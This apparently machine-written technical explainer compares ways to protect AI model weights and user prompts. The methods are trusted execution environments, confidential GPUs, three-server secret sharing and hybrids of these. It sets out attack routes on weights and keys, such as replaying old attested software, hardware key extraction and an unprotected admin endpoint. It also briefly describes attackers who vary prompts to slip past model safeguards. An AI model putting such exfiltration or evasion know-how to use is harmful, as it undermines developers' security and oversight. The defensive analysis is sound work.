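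### One secret behind every answer

The service keeps the same weights in memory for as long as it runs and uses them to answer every request, so a thief who copies them once has the whole model. Copying one prompt reveals information about only one patient. The AI company can't cancel stolen weights as it would a stolen password, because the thief still has the old model even if the company trains a new one.

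Weights also take up far more space than a prompt. In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimated that the largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights. At 16 bits each, a trillion weights fill 2 terabytes. Their size helps defenders because moving terabytes out of a building takes time. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research institute RAND suggests using hardware to limit all traffic leaving a protected site, perhaps to 5% of the weights' size per year.

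For a 2-terabyte model, that limit is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 3 kilobytes per second, including ordinary answers. The confidential H100 in the Anonym test produced about 1,200 tokens per second, or roughly 5 kilobytes of text, so one busy GPU would exceed the limit. RAND says the limit needs more research. A popular chat service would need a much higher limit or would have to spread its traffic over many sites.

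In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They expect states to want models that can automate AI research, which they think will be worth more to a developer than selling access to customers. Few hospitals have notes that would attract an attack on that scale.

### Encrypting the weights and guarding the key

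In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the AI company encrypts the finished weights with a data key and puts them in ordinary cloud storage. A key management system holds a second key, which encrypts the data key. A server then unlocks the weights in four steps:

1. The program inside the TEE copies in the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key.
2. It creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its attestation report.
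3. The key management system checks the report, decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with that public key and sends it back.
4. The program opens the data key with its private key, which has never left the TEE, and decrypts the weights.

The cloud company carries all these messages but can't read the data key or the weights.

The key management system is an attractive target because an attacker who controls it can decrypt the weights without breaking the TEE. The most convenient choice is the cloud company's own system. But an intruder who took over the AI company's administrator account could edit the system's policy to approve their own requests, then decrypt the stored weights. The cloud company could also bypass the policy, although the design is meant to prevent this.

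The AI company can run the key management system on its own machines, but then its engineers must write the attestation checks correctly and secure a connection over the internet. It can also run the system inside the TEE, so the key never leaves. This is difficult because some TEEs have no permanent storage and would lose the key at a restart. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key management system offline except when a server has to load the weights.

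Their program inside the TEE is a general loader that can run many models and contains no secrets of its own, so the AI company can let everyone inspect its code without revealing the model's architecture. Nvidia, by contrast, says the parties usually don't need unrestricted access to each other's source code. They can instead agree on signed software, permitted network connections, logging rules and a key-release policy. Nvidia accepts that source review may be necessary where code handles customers' data, as it does in the hospital's case.

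The design protects weights only after the AI company encrypts them. Before that, readable copies normally exist on the machines that trained the model, and a thief would look there first. The company can destroy those copies or train the model inside a TEE.

Red Hat and the Tinfoil community are working on a way to deliver model weights as encrypted container images. Container images are the standard packages for cloud software, so existing tools could store and distribute a secret model like any other program. Red Hat described this as development work, not a supported product.

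### Bringing the AI chip inside

The TEE must include the chip that does most of the computing. If that chip has its own TEE, the AI company can release the key to the chip alone. The CPU then only forwards encrypted data and doesn't need a TEE.

Weights reach Nvidia's current GPUs through the CPU's TEE. Thiergart and colleagues note that even Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend on that TEE. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require trusting the CPU. A GPU with such a design would have been much less exposed to TEE.fail, an attack that began with the CPU.

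A chip without its own trusted execution environment (TEE) can be connected to the CPU's TEE. Either the hardware lets only the TEE communicate with the chip, or the whole virtual machine, including the chip, is treated as the TEE. Data passes unencrypted between the CPU and the chip, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that this arrangement is not completely secure. The chip would still have to isolate its memory and disable its debugging tools.

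### Inherited flaws and new ones

Pattern Labs and Anthropic classify the risks by source. Systemic risks come from the components the AI company buys. Examples are a flaw in the CPU's isolation, a stolen attestation key and malicious code planted at a supplier. The company can install updates and hire people to look for undiscovered flaws, but it can't redesign the chip.

Introduced risks come from how the company builds its own system. For example, it might leave the TEE in debug mode, which lets an operator watch the program run. It might also find a bug in an old version of the program but forget to revoke that version's access to the keys. An attacker could then start the old version on genuine hardware, pass attestation, exploit the bug and take the weights.

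Model weights are so large that a company encrypting many models with one key may exceed the amount of data the cipher can safely protect per key. Attackers can also copy encrypted weights now and wait years for someone to steal the key or break the cipher. By then, an old model may have lost much of its value, although data such as a patient's notes may still be sensitive.

### RAND's conditions and today's GPUs

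RAND defines five security levels for model weights. A level 4 system can probably stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups, which can run more than 100 such operations a year. A level 5 system could plausibly stop most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. In 2024, RAND said no one could yet achieve level 5.

RAND's experts disagreed about much of what levels 4 and 5 require, but overwhelmingly agreed on the importance of confidential computing. RAND includes it from level 4, with three conditions:

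| RAND's condition | Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs |
|---|---|
| The TEE protects against physical attack | No, Nvidia excludes physical attack |
| The key that encrypts the weights is created in the TEE and never leaves it | Not in Nvidia's reference design, which releases the key from outside |
| Only audited, signed code runs, and it outputs nothing except the model's answer | Possible, if someone audits the code; much of Nvidia's own software is closed |

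RAND called confidential GPUs "nascent" in mid-2024. Cloud companies have since put them into production, but they still do not meet the physical condition. An AI company can partly make up for this with guards, locked racks and records of who enters, measures RAND also requires at level 4. RAND suspected that a standard cloud service could not meet its storage rules and that a developer would need a more specialised one.

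Thiergart and colleagues go further in their draft for level 5, which would keep weights in "weight enclaves", each within one building, on a network with no outside connections. Hardware would limit the traffic leaving each enclave, and staff would have to move anything larger on encrypted physical media. This design suits a developer's internal research, but it rules out serving the public from the same network.

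They also describe an attack that attestation alone may not stop, in which an attacker combines several individually authorised operations to copy out the weights. One remedy is to run only larger blocks of code that someone has checked for leaks, both alone and in combination.

The groups behind these recommendations overlap. Dan Lahav, who heads Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), co-wrote RAND's report, and Thiergart and colleagues thank Irregular's technology chief, among others. The agreement between the recommendations is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent assessments would be.

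### What Anthropic and OpenAI say

The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic presents principles for a system but does not describe one that Anthropic operates. When Irregular announced the paper, it called confidential computing a "promising" and "emerging" way to secure weights, which suggests that this use was not yet routine.

According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both set goals for confidential computing in 2024. OpenAI put confidential computing on AI chips first in its list of secure infrastructure for advanced AI, and Google DeepMind included confidential TPUs at the highest security level of its Frontier Safety Framework. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* guesses that OpenAI and Anthropic are building confidential systems that would protect both weights and prompts.

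24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained and served GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs in Oracle's cloud. Those chips have a confidential mode, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI used it or whether Oracle's administrators could read the weights. OpenAI's Private Inference pilot is better evidence of real use, though OpenAI presents it as protection for prompts.

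The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were between RAND's security levels 2 and 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. This is one person's undated estimate, but it fits the lack of detailed public claims. Level 3 is meant to protect against criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and RAND doesn't ask for confidential computing until level 4.

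Developers currently usually protect model weights by keeping them on servers they own or rent and selling access to the model's answers. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference architecture describes this as a compromise because many customers want to process their data on machines they control.

### Models in the customer's building

Nvidia's architecture is meant to let an AI company install a secret model on a customer's own machines. A hospital, for example, could keep its notes on site and pay for servers instead of for each token. The AI company sends the encrypted model and sets the conditions for releasing its key. The hospital decides who may use the model, where answers go and how long to keep records. The AI company has no access to the hospital's systems or logs, and the hospital never receives readable weights.

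Nvidia also offers a version for containers. In October 2026 it added Confidential Bare Metal for AI developers that rent whole physical servers and want to manage all the software themselves. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that Nvidia extended confidential computing to its Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks at the same time. Each rack contains 72 GPUs, so it can hold models with trillions of weights that don't fit on eight.

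Several companies have announced or planned systems of this kind:

| Company | What it protects | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini models | Customers' data centres, on Blackwell GPUs |
| SpaceXAI, with Dell | Its model weights and customers' data | Customers' sites, on Blackwell GPUs |
| Deepgram, with Fortanix | Speech-model weights and audio | Regulated customers' sites |
| Cohere | Models in its Model Vault | Plans to add Confidential Bare Metal |

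Google's case matters most because Gemini is one of the strongest model families. Nvidia says its confidential computing protects sensitive code in Gemini from unauthorised access when Google installs the models at a customer's site. Nvidia also presents the SpaceXAI and Deepgram projects as success stories, but gives no figures for customers or machines. All these descriptions are marketing, so they are better evidence of which hardware the companies chose than of how well it works.

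The weights are also most at risk in a customer's building. The hospital controls both the host software and the physical server, which is all the access the TEE.fail attack required. A dishonest customer could work on the machine for months without getting past anyone else's guards. The AI company can choose its customers carefully and write penalties into the contract, but it can't recover the weights once they are copied. It might reasonably offer only older or smaller models for use on customers' premises.

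### Chips without a confidential mode

Nvidia makes only some of the chips that run leading models. Anthropic uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips as well as Nvidia GPUs, and Converge Digest reports that the company also leases computing capacity from smaller clouds and competitors. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so strong protection on Nvidia GPUs does little good if the same model also runs on a less secure chip.

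In early 2026 elsiejang1 found, from public documents, that only Nvidia's accelerators had confidential computing built into the chip:

| Chip | Protection in early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell | Confidential mode on the chip |
| AMD Instinct | Can connect to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD CPU; no TEE on the chip |
| Google TPU | Verified startup, but no confidential mode on the chip |
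| AWS Trainium and Inferentia | Isolation by AWS's Nitro system; no confidential mode on the chip |

A Google representative confirmed at a workshop in October 2025 that TPUs lacked confidential computing, 17 months after Google DeepMind had named confidential TPUs as a goal. She said that Google might add the feature to its plans if demand grew.

In June 2026, *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) described Google Cloud's new confidential services, and every AI chip it named was Nvidia's. These services included the system that extends Apple's Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. That system combines Intel's TDX with Blackwell GPUs instead of using Apple's own chips. Google may have made progress since then that it hasn't announced.

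Weights can still have some protection without a confidential mode. Google runs its own Private AI Compute on TPUs, and AWS can check a machine's software before releasing the key to the weights. But the AI company then has to trust an isolation system from the cloud company, which is one of the parties it wants to keep out.

Thiergart and colleagues expect the necessary hardware security features to take years to develop, so security has to be part of the early design of custom chips, including the one OpenAI is developing with Broadcom. In the meantime, a developer can keep its most valuable weights only on confidential GPUs, but this limits its other chips to less sensitive models.

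### Splitting the weights among three servers

Secret sharing could protect weights without any special chip, since no server would hold a readable weight. But each server holds two of the three parts of every weight, and each part is as large as the number it hides, so every server stores twice the size of the model. PUMA's number format increases storage further because it uses 64 bits, while ordinary models use 16 or fewer. A trillion weights that normally fill 2 terabytes would take 16 terabytes on each server and 48 terabytes in total. Servers can save disk space by generating the random parts from short seeds, but they must still produce the full numbers to compute with them.

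Secret sharing would also conflict with RAND's limit on outgoing traffic. LLaMA-7B's weights fill 14 gigabytes at 16 bits, so the 5% limit would allow 0.7 gigabytes a year. PUMA's three servers exchanged 3.9 gigabytes to produce two tokens, or about 1.3 gigabytes per server. The limit matters less with secret sharing, because one server's parts are useless alone. But removing the limit would let an intruder who controlled two servers copy both sets of parts.

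When a model runs in a customer's building, secret sharing has a clear advantage over a confidential GPU. A hospital that ran one of the three servers could open it and attach any device without learning the weights. But the other two servers would have to be elsewhere, so secret shares of the patients' notes would have to leave the building.

None of the developers named above describes protecting its production weights this way.

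## Why have providers chosen hardware over secret sharing?

The main reason developers have given is speed, but they were discussing homomorphic encryption rather than secret sharing. Other likely reasons follow from how the two methods work. Trusted hardware lets a company keep its existing software, run the service without partners, and scan prompts for misuse with little overhead.

### What developers have said

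In a footnote, Pattern Labs and Anthropic rule out "ideas such as" homomorphic encryption because of scale and performance. That phrase could also cover MPC, which the footnote does not name. The same objection applies to PUMA, though the companies may not have had a three-operator design in mind.

OpenAI's stated reason for choosing hardware concerns misuse. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this infrastructure, argues that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can support strong safeguards without giving staff routine access to users' data. The summary of the talk lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates, but does not compare hardware with MPC.

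Pal criticizes MPC more directly in *Privacy Challenges in the Age of Open Weights Large Language Models* (2025), written for the company Ritual. Pal argues that the servers must exchange gigabytes of data and that some of the faster designs need retraining or new formulas for each model. Ritual had a reason to stress these problems because it was about to present a rival method, but measurements published by MPC's own developers support the point about data exchange.

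Apple uses homomorphic encryption for caller lookups but trusted hardware for language models, which suggests that the choice depends more on the size of the task than on any general distrust of cryptography.

### The same software, with the same bugs

A TEE can run ordinary serving software almost unchanged. NEAR AI, which sells private inference, uses SGLang, an open-source program that many conventional services also run. When SGLang's developers add support for a new kind of model, NEAR AI can install the new version and publish its fingerprint.

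With secret sharing, engineers need a protocol for every operation in the model, and the fastest protocols are often specific to one model. NIMBUS, a 2024 system that Pal estimates is about three times as fast as PUMA, approximates GELU with formulas fitted to the numbers that reach it in a given model. It uses a quadratic formula between −2.1 and 0.2 and straight lines elsewhere, and adjusts the ranges for each layer. Another model produces different numbers, so engineers have to collect sample texts and fit the formulas again.

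Mixture-of-experts models cause a bigger problem. They contain many feed-forward parts, called experts, and send each token through only a few. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for each token. Three servers cannot openly skip the other experts, because the choice of expert reveals something about the token. The simplest safe method is to run every expert and cancel the unwanted results, as PUMA does with its GELU formulas. For DeepSeek-R1, that would take roughly 18 times as much matrix arithmetic as running only the chosen experts.

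Long prompts are also harder for the three servers. A 10,000-token prompt has 100 times as many attention scores as a 1,000-token prompt, and the servers must exchange messages to apply softmax to them all. Pal cites measurements from an older framework, CrypTen, in which softmax generated about 15 times as much traffic as the matrix products.

Batching helps both methods, but it helps GPUs more. A GPU that answers 50 people at once can read each weight from memory once and use it for all of them. The three servers in secret sharing can put 50 requests into the same rounds of messages, which saves waiting time, but they still send about 50 times as much data as for one request.

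Providers that reuse ordinary software also inherit its flaws. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes an attack on NEAR AI between 6 and 8 November 2026. SGLang has an administrative function for updating weights that can run incoming data as code. It should require a password, but NEAR AI had never set one. Through a second flaw, in NEAR AI's own proxy, an attacker reached one of SGLang's administrative functions and ran malicious code. Volunteer reviewers had noticed the missing password in August, but not the rest of the attack route. Attestation could not have stopped the attack, because the machine had loaded the software it was supposed to.

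With secret sharing, the intruder would have had to repeat the attack on a second server, which might have been easy if both ran the same faulty program.

### One operator instead of three

A company can offer confidential inference by renting suitable machines, without asking another organisation to help run the service. In *confidential processing* (November 2026), jer and extro described how their company, sol pbc, does this for a journal app. The app normally runs a small model on the user's own computer, but if that computer is too old, sol pbc runs the same model on confidential hardware in Microsoft's Azure.

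The app checks the evidence from AMD and Nvidia before it sends anything, and refuses processors with outdated firmware. The expected values are in the app's open-source code, so sol pbc cannot change them without releasing a visible update. To use secret sharing instead, the company would have to find two independent organisations willing to run servers for an optional feature.

A large AI company could afford to pay two partners, but its customers might object to them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that businesses described adding even one "trusted data vendor" as a lot of work, because they have to notify their own customers, change contracts and meet internal rules for storing and auditing data. A three-server service could add two vendors.

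The hospital's lawyers would probably want a contract with each operator. They might argue that a server with only random pieces holds no patient data, but the US health department already applies its rules to cloud companies that store encrypted records without the key.

Releasing new models would also take more coordination. Anthropic released three versions of its Fable model between June and November 2026. In a three-server service, it would have had to split the weights again for each version, and all three operators would have had to install and test compatible software before customers could use the new model.

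### Looking for misuse across many requests

AI companies want to detect customers who use their models for cyberattacks or other serious harm, but checking each request separately is not enough. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) describes an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards.

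On 9 June 2026 Anthropic therefore began keeping prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers who previously had zero data retention. A small group of approved reviewers can read conversations that automated systems flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. According to Axios, Anthropic wrote in a risk report that the rule would be unpopular and pose "real risks to our business success". Anthropic adopted the rule despite these risks, so it probably believes its own security argument, but this doesn't show that the rule catches many attackers.

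Anthropic lost customers because of the rule. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, would not run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

OpenAI previewed an alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's related requests. The text stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under keys that only the customer holds. If the system finds a problem, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI can still act on the alert, and customers who want to appeal can choose to share the text. By late November, according to 凤凰网,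 OpenAI's privacy offer for businesses consisted of Private Safety Processing and Private Inference.

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), announced in September, work in a similar way:

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is kept | With Anthropic or the cloud platform | Optionally in the customer's own cloud account | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys |
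| Who reviews a flagged case | Approved reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| What the AI company's staff can see | The text of flagged conversations | No text, if the customer chooses fully automated review | The alert's category and severity |
| Status | In force since June 2026 | Phased introduction from autumn 2026 | Early customers from August 2026, with wider release planned from September |

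In late November the 30-day rule was still the default for versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models* (2026). Eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero data retention while they waited for EFS.

Before Anthropic announced EFS, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia described its disagreement with OpenAI in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Gogia said Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold only the alert. Gogia also pointed out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information.

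The DeepLearning.AI article makes a more serious criticism of both schemes. A promise that employees can't see the text does not mean that the company's software can't, because the software has to decrypt the text to scan it. When OpenAI and Anthropic announced their schemes, neither explained how it would protect the text at that moment. (OpenAI published a white paper on its scheme later.)

### A safety check in a TEE or on secret shares

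A TEE could protect the text during the scan. The program that serves the model would encrypt each conversation under the hospital's key and store it. A separate monitoring program, also in a TEE, would obtain the key after attestation, read the last 30 days of conversations together and release only a category and a severity. Meta already runs a simpler check on WhatsApp's message summaries, using a guard model in a separate TEE.

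Three servers could run a similar check on secret shares, at least for one request at a time. A small classifier reads the text in a single pass, while the language model needs another pass for every token it writes, so the check would add little to the work of producing a secret-shared answer. The history would also take up little space. PUMA's format uses 16 bytes per token on each server, so a billion tokens would fill 16 gigabytes per server.

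Searching that history is much harder. An ordinary program can sort prompts into groups and compare only those in the same group, but the groups depend on the text, so the three servers cannot form them openly without leaking information about the prompts. The simplest safe method is to compare every pair. If each comparison needed 100 bytes of traffic, a thousand prompts would take about 50 megabytes (500,000 pairs), and a million would take about 50 terabytes (500 billion pairs). Three servers could therefore monitor one hospital's prompts this way, but probably not those of all an AI company's customers.

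Secret sharing does make it harder for the AI company to change the check on its own. If an alert has ten possible categories and four levels of severity, there are only 40 combinations, so one alert reveals little about the text. But a company that can rewrite the classifier can scan the same text again for something else, such as mentions of a merger, and learn a little more each time. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed its exact criteria when the DeepLearning.AI article appeared.

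If the classifier runs in the AI company's TEE, the hospital can notice a change only by checking the software's fingerprint. The company may not let the hospital see the new rules, since an attacker could use them to avoid detection. With three servers, the other two operators would have to install the new classifier too. They could refuse, although they would not know what it detects if its weights were secret.

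### The case against choosing hardware

Trusted hardware may suit providers better than it protects users. The AI company keeps sole control of the service, shares no revenue with other operators and can still advertise that its staff cannot read prompts. A user such as a hospital, however, has to trust a few chip makers and whoever guards the data center. A flaw in one maker's chips can affect customers of every cloud company that uses them. Three-party servers use the same makers' chips, but an attacker would have to exploit the flaw at two separate companies.

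A company can set up a TEE service alone, which makes it possible to do so carelessly. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. The marketplace OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which offers only TEE-based inference. According to Miller, Phala's breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind Phala and NEAR AI, and of no bug bounty that covers such providers.

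The disconnection also affects estimates of Phala's size. Miller reports that Phala handled 40 to 75 billion tokens a day through OpenRouter in the month up to 11 November, and none afterwards. The 648,000 tokens recorded for 11 November were therefore probably the last of that traffic.

These objections show that hardware protects users less than providers' advertising suggests, but not that users would be safer if providers had chosen secret sharing for large models. A hospital that had to wait hours for a summary would probably go back to an ordinary server.

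### Jobs that suit three servers

The waiting time matters much less for small calculations, especially among organisations that already distrust one another, as in the Estonian study of tax and education records. Three hospitals could compare their infection rates in the same way, with each running one server, so they would not need outside operators.

Small classifiers are also practical if a delay of a few seconds is acceptable. FuseFSS is projected to take 3.4 seconds per text with BERT-base, so a hospital could sort its incoming letters overnight. However, that speed applies to an open classifier rather than one its owner wants to hide.

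Private lookups need even less computation, and some need only two servers. Suppose both servers hold the same list of four numbers, 5, 9, 12 and 6, and the hospital wants the third without revealing its choice. The hospital flips a coin for each position to choose a random set, say the first and fourth, and asks server A for the sum, 11. It then adds the third position to the set and asks server B for that sum, 23. The difference is 12, the number it wanted. (If the random set had already included the third position, the hospital would have removed it for server B.) Each server sees only a random set of positions, so neither can tell which number the hospital wanted unless they compare requests.

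A hospital could use this method to fetch a drug's entry from a reference list without revealing which drug it looked up. Each server adds up about half the list for every request, which is quick for thousands of entries but slow for an index of the whole web. Apple's caller lookup takes more computation but does not need a second operator.

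## Can the two approaches be combined?

Secret sharing fails if two of the three operators collude, and a TEE fails if someone breaks the hardware. If each of the three servers runs inside a TEE, an attacker has to overcome both protections. The approaches can also be combined for speed, either by giving each server a small trusted chip for the slowest steps or by using secret sharing for only part of the model.

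### A TEE around each server

The hospital and the AI company split their data as before, but each server handles its pieces inside a TEE. The hospital's software checks an attestation report from every server before sending anything. An operator cannot read even the pieces on its own machine, so the hospital no longer relies only on contracts to keep the operators from pooling their data. An attacker must defeat the TEEs on two servers to recover a prompt.

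In *Loricae*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use secret sharing to hide the data and TEEs to make each server follow the protocol. They ask why anyone would combine the two, since secret sharing only slows the work down if the TEEs are reliable, and it is unclear what the TEEs contribute if they aren't. They answer that some of a TEE's protections are stronger than others. Side channels often leak the data a program handles, but cryptographic keys are usually safer because experts write and audit the code that uses them.

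The TEE then replaces the slow checks that systems such as Mosformer use against malicious servers. On a local network, Loricae was 1.2 to 71.4 times as fast as existing protocols that protect against malicious servers, and on a wide-area network it was 1.2 to 32 times as fast. A semi-honest protocol moved into a TEE must be changed to verify everything it loads from the operator's disk, including random numbers prepared in advance and saved states for restarting after a crash. Otherwise, an operator could supply an old file of random numbers and make the program use the same mask twice, which would reveal the difference between two secrets.

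TEE.fail undermines part of this reasoning because it extracted a signing key, the kind of secret Li and colleagues expect a TEE to protect. An operator with such a key could run altered software and still pass attestation. Secret sharing would still hide the data from an operator who only watched, but the TEE would no longer stop an operator from sending wrong numbers.

### The speed of MPC inside TEEs

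TEEs add little to MPC's running time. *TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared MPC inside Intel TDX with the same kind of MPC on ordinary servers. The TEE version took less than 10% longer on most tasks and less than 18% longer on the worst one, a simple statistical model. MPC itself is still slow. PUMA takes 200 seconds to generate one token, and would take 236 if it slowed down by 18%.

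Ant Group has been developing this combination since 2021 under the name TECC. It places all the servers in one data centre, where they exchange messages over an internal network at about 25 gigabits per second. According to *Trusted‑Environment‑Based Cryptographic Computing (TECC)*, a post on Ant's technology blog, AntTech, TECC can train a decision-tree model on a billion samples within an hour, using hardware that costs less than ten times as much as the hardware for ordinary processing. When Ant received a patent on the design, AntTech said it gave a 10- to 100-fold speed-up, depending on the number of machines and how easily the task can be divided among them.

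Ant's posts give no speeds for language models. A fast internal network would not help PUMA much, because its LLaMA-7B test already ran on one. Parallel machines might help more. With a hundredfold speed-up, the top of Ant's range, PUMA would still take two seconds per token and would need far more hardware. AntTech's summary of Ant's white paper lists GPU acceleration among the things TECC still needs.

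### If an attack breaks one chip maker

Suppose an attacker controls one server, can open it, and has a method like TEE.fail that works on one maker's chips. The loss depends on how the hospital and the AI company have arranged their machines:

| Arrangement | What the attacker reads | What the attacker needs to read everything |
|---|---|---|
| One confidential GPU | Every prompt sent to that machine, and all the weights | Nothing more |
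| Three TEEs from one maker | Two random pieces of each number, which reveal nothing | The same attack on a second server |
| Three TEEs from three makers | Two random pieces of each number, which reveal nothing | An attack on a second maker's TEE, and access to that server |

If all three TEEs come from one maker, the outcome of an attack depends on who can reach the second server. If one company keeps all three servers in the same building, as in TECC, its technicians can repeat the attack on the second, and the loss is as complete as with a single GPU. If three independent companies run the servers, the attacker needs a second company's help or a second break-in, so the hospital has about the same protection as from secret sharing without TEEs.

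Using one maker's hardware for all three servers is even weaker if an attacker steals a key. The attacker could extract a key from one second-hand Intel machine and use it to sign reports for two fake servers. If the AI company's software accepted any genuine Intel machine, it would send those servers enough pieces to rebuild the model. Checking each machine's permanent identifier would prevent this. If each server came from a different maker, an attacker with an Intel key could impersonate only the Intel server.

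Using hardware from three makers protects less against physical attacks than the table suggests, because their designs share weaknesses. The TEE.fail attack also recovered keys from a program inside an AMD confidential virtual machine, and Goodin describes the physical attacks of 2025 as weakening the defences of Nvidia, AMD and Intel. A company with both Intel and AMD servers might be able to attack both with much the same equipment. Using different makers helps more against firmware flaws such as Fabricked, which affected only AMD.

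The mix of TEEs also has to be chosen carefully, because a single flaw could still expose enough shares to reveal the secret. Xu and colleagues tested a group of four servers, two with Intel TDX, one with Intel SGX and one with CSV, a TEE from the Chinese chip maker Hygon. Any two of the four shares reveal the secret in their scheme, so a flaw in TDX alone would be enough to reveal it. A flaw common to all Intel chips would expose three shares. They used this group only to measure speed, and their design includes a rule against mixes that a single flaw could defeat.

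Their system can also recover after a security break. When a hardware maker announces a flaw, the other servers vote out the affected machines and refresh the shares. In a test with four TDX servers, removing one server and refreshing 1,000 stored items took about 2.4 seconds. That is fast enough for passwords and keys, but refreshing a language model's billions of weights would probably take much longer.

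Finding three makers is harder if the servers need GPUs. In early 2026 only Nvidia's AI chips had a confidential mode built in, so three servers with confidential GPUs would all depend on Nvidia. Using CPUs from three different makers would avoid this, but CPUs are much slower at matrix arithmetic.

### One company, three clouds

Signal, the encrypted messaging app, has used three kinds of TEE to protect its users' backup keys. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, SVR3, which splits a secret among Intel SGX machines at Microsoft, AMD SEV-SNP machines at Google and Nitro machines at AWS. An attacker has to break all three to get the secret. By July 2024 Signal had rolled out part of the system to millions of users. SVR3 may no longer be in use, because Signal removed a "deprecated" SVR3 field from its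 server code in January 2025.

Signal rented all three sets of machines itself. Connell and colleagues considered spreading trust over several organisations, but wrote that reliable ones are hard to find and expensive. Signal instead used three kinds of TEE in three clouds, which gave it separate points of failure without a partner. An AI company could do the same rather than rely on two outside operators.

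A secret-shared language model would be much more expensive to run, however. Recovering a key takes 365 milliseconds, and the servers cost a quarter of a cent per user per year. Users rarely need to recover a key, and Connell and colleagues chose a protocol in which the three clouds never exchange messages. To run a secret-shared language model, the clouds would have to exchange gigabytes for every few tokens.

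Other companies use the combination for small secrets. Blockdaemon, which sells software for cryptocurrency wallets, runs three servers that hold pieces of signing keys inside TEEs. On Microsoft's cloud, all three servers use AMD SEV-SNP, so they all depend on AMD.

An AI company could split the key to its weights in this way, so that an intruder at one cloud company could not decrypt the stored model. But the machine that runs the model needs the whole key, so TEE.fail would still work there.

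### A small trusted chip for the slow steps

*Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning with Lightweight Trusted Hardware* (Huang, Hoang and colleagues, 2022) describes STAMP, a system that adds a small security chip to each of three servers and leaves their main processors untrusted. The chip is similar to the one that many computers use to check their own startup. It helps with steps such as comparisons, which are slow under MPC but easy for a chip that works on the unencrypted values. In AlexNet, an image model from 2012, multiplications and other linear steps took 85% of the time in ordinary execution but only 5% under MPC, where steps such as comparisons took the other 95%.

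The servers compute matrix products on replicated shares, as PUMA does. For a comparison, they send the shares in protected form to a chip, which recovers the number, compares it and returns the result as new random shares. This avoids the long exchange of carries. The chip is too slow to compute all the exponentials in softmax, so it gives part of that work to the ordinary processor in a form that hides the values.

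In tests with semi-honest servers, GPUs and a wide-area network, STAMP was 4 to 63 times as fast as the earlier systems Falcon and AriaNN and sent between a twelfth and about a quarter as much data. The models tested included the image classifiers VGG16 and ResNet18 and a Transformer for Wikipedia text, all far smaller than current language models. The gain would probably be smaller in PUMA's LLaMA-7B test, where the servers spent most of their time computing rather than waiting for messages.

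In STAMP, as in any such three-server system, two colluding operators can read everything without breaking a chip. Someone who breaks one chip can read the numbers that pass through it, which may include the values before and after a matrix multiplication. An attacker could try to calculate the weights from these values, as researchers did with the shuffled designs. However, the chip is easier to defend than a large processor, whose caches and speculative execution have caused many TEE flaws. Kunpeng's *KCAL*, a software library for Huawei's server chips, also uses a TEE to reduce the communication in MPC, but its listed uses are basic operations such as finding the common entries in two lists.

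In *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2026) address the large keys that two-server systems such as SIGMA need. They place a protected circuit beside each GPU's cache to generate the keys locally, so no dealer has to deliver them. An earlier version of the design cut the time to run BERT-Base on a local network from 18.8 to 1.42 seconds, and the data sent in advance from 17.1 to 0.1 gigabytes.

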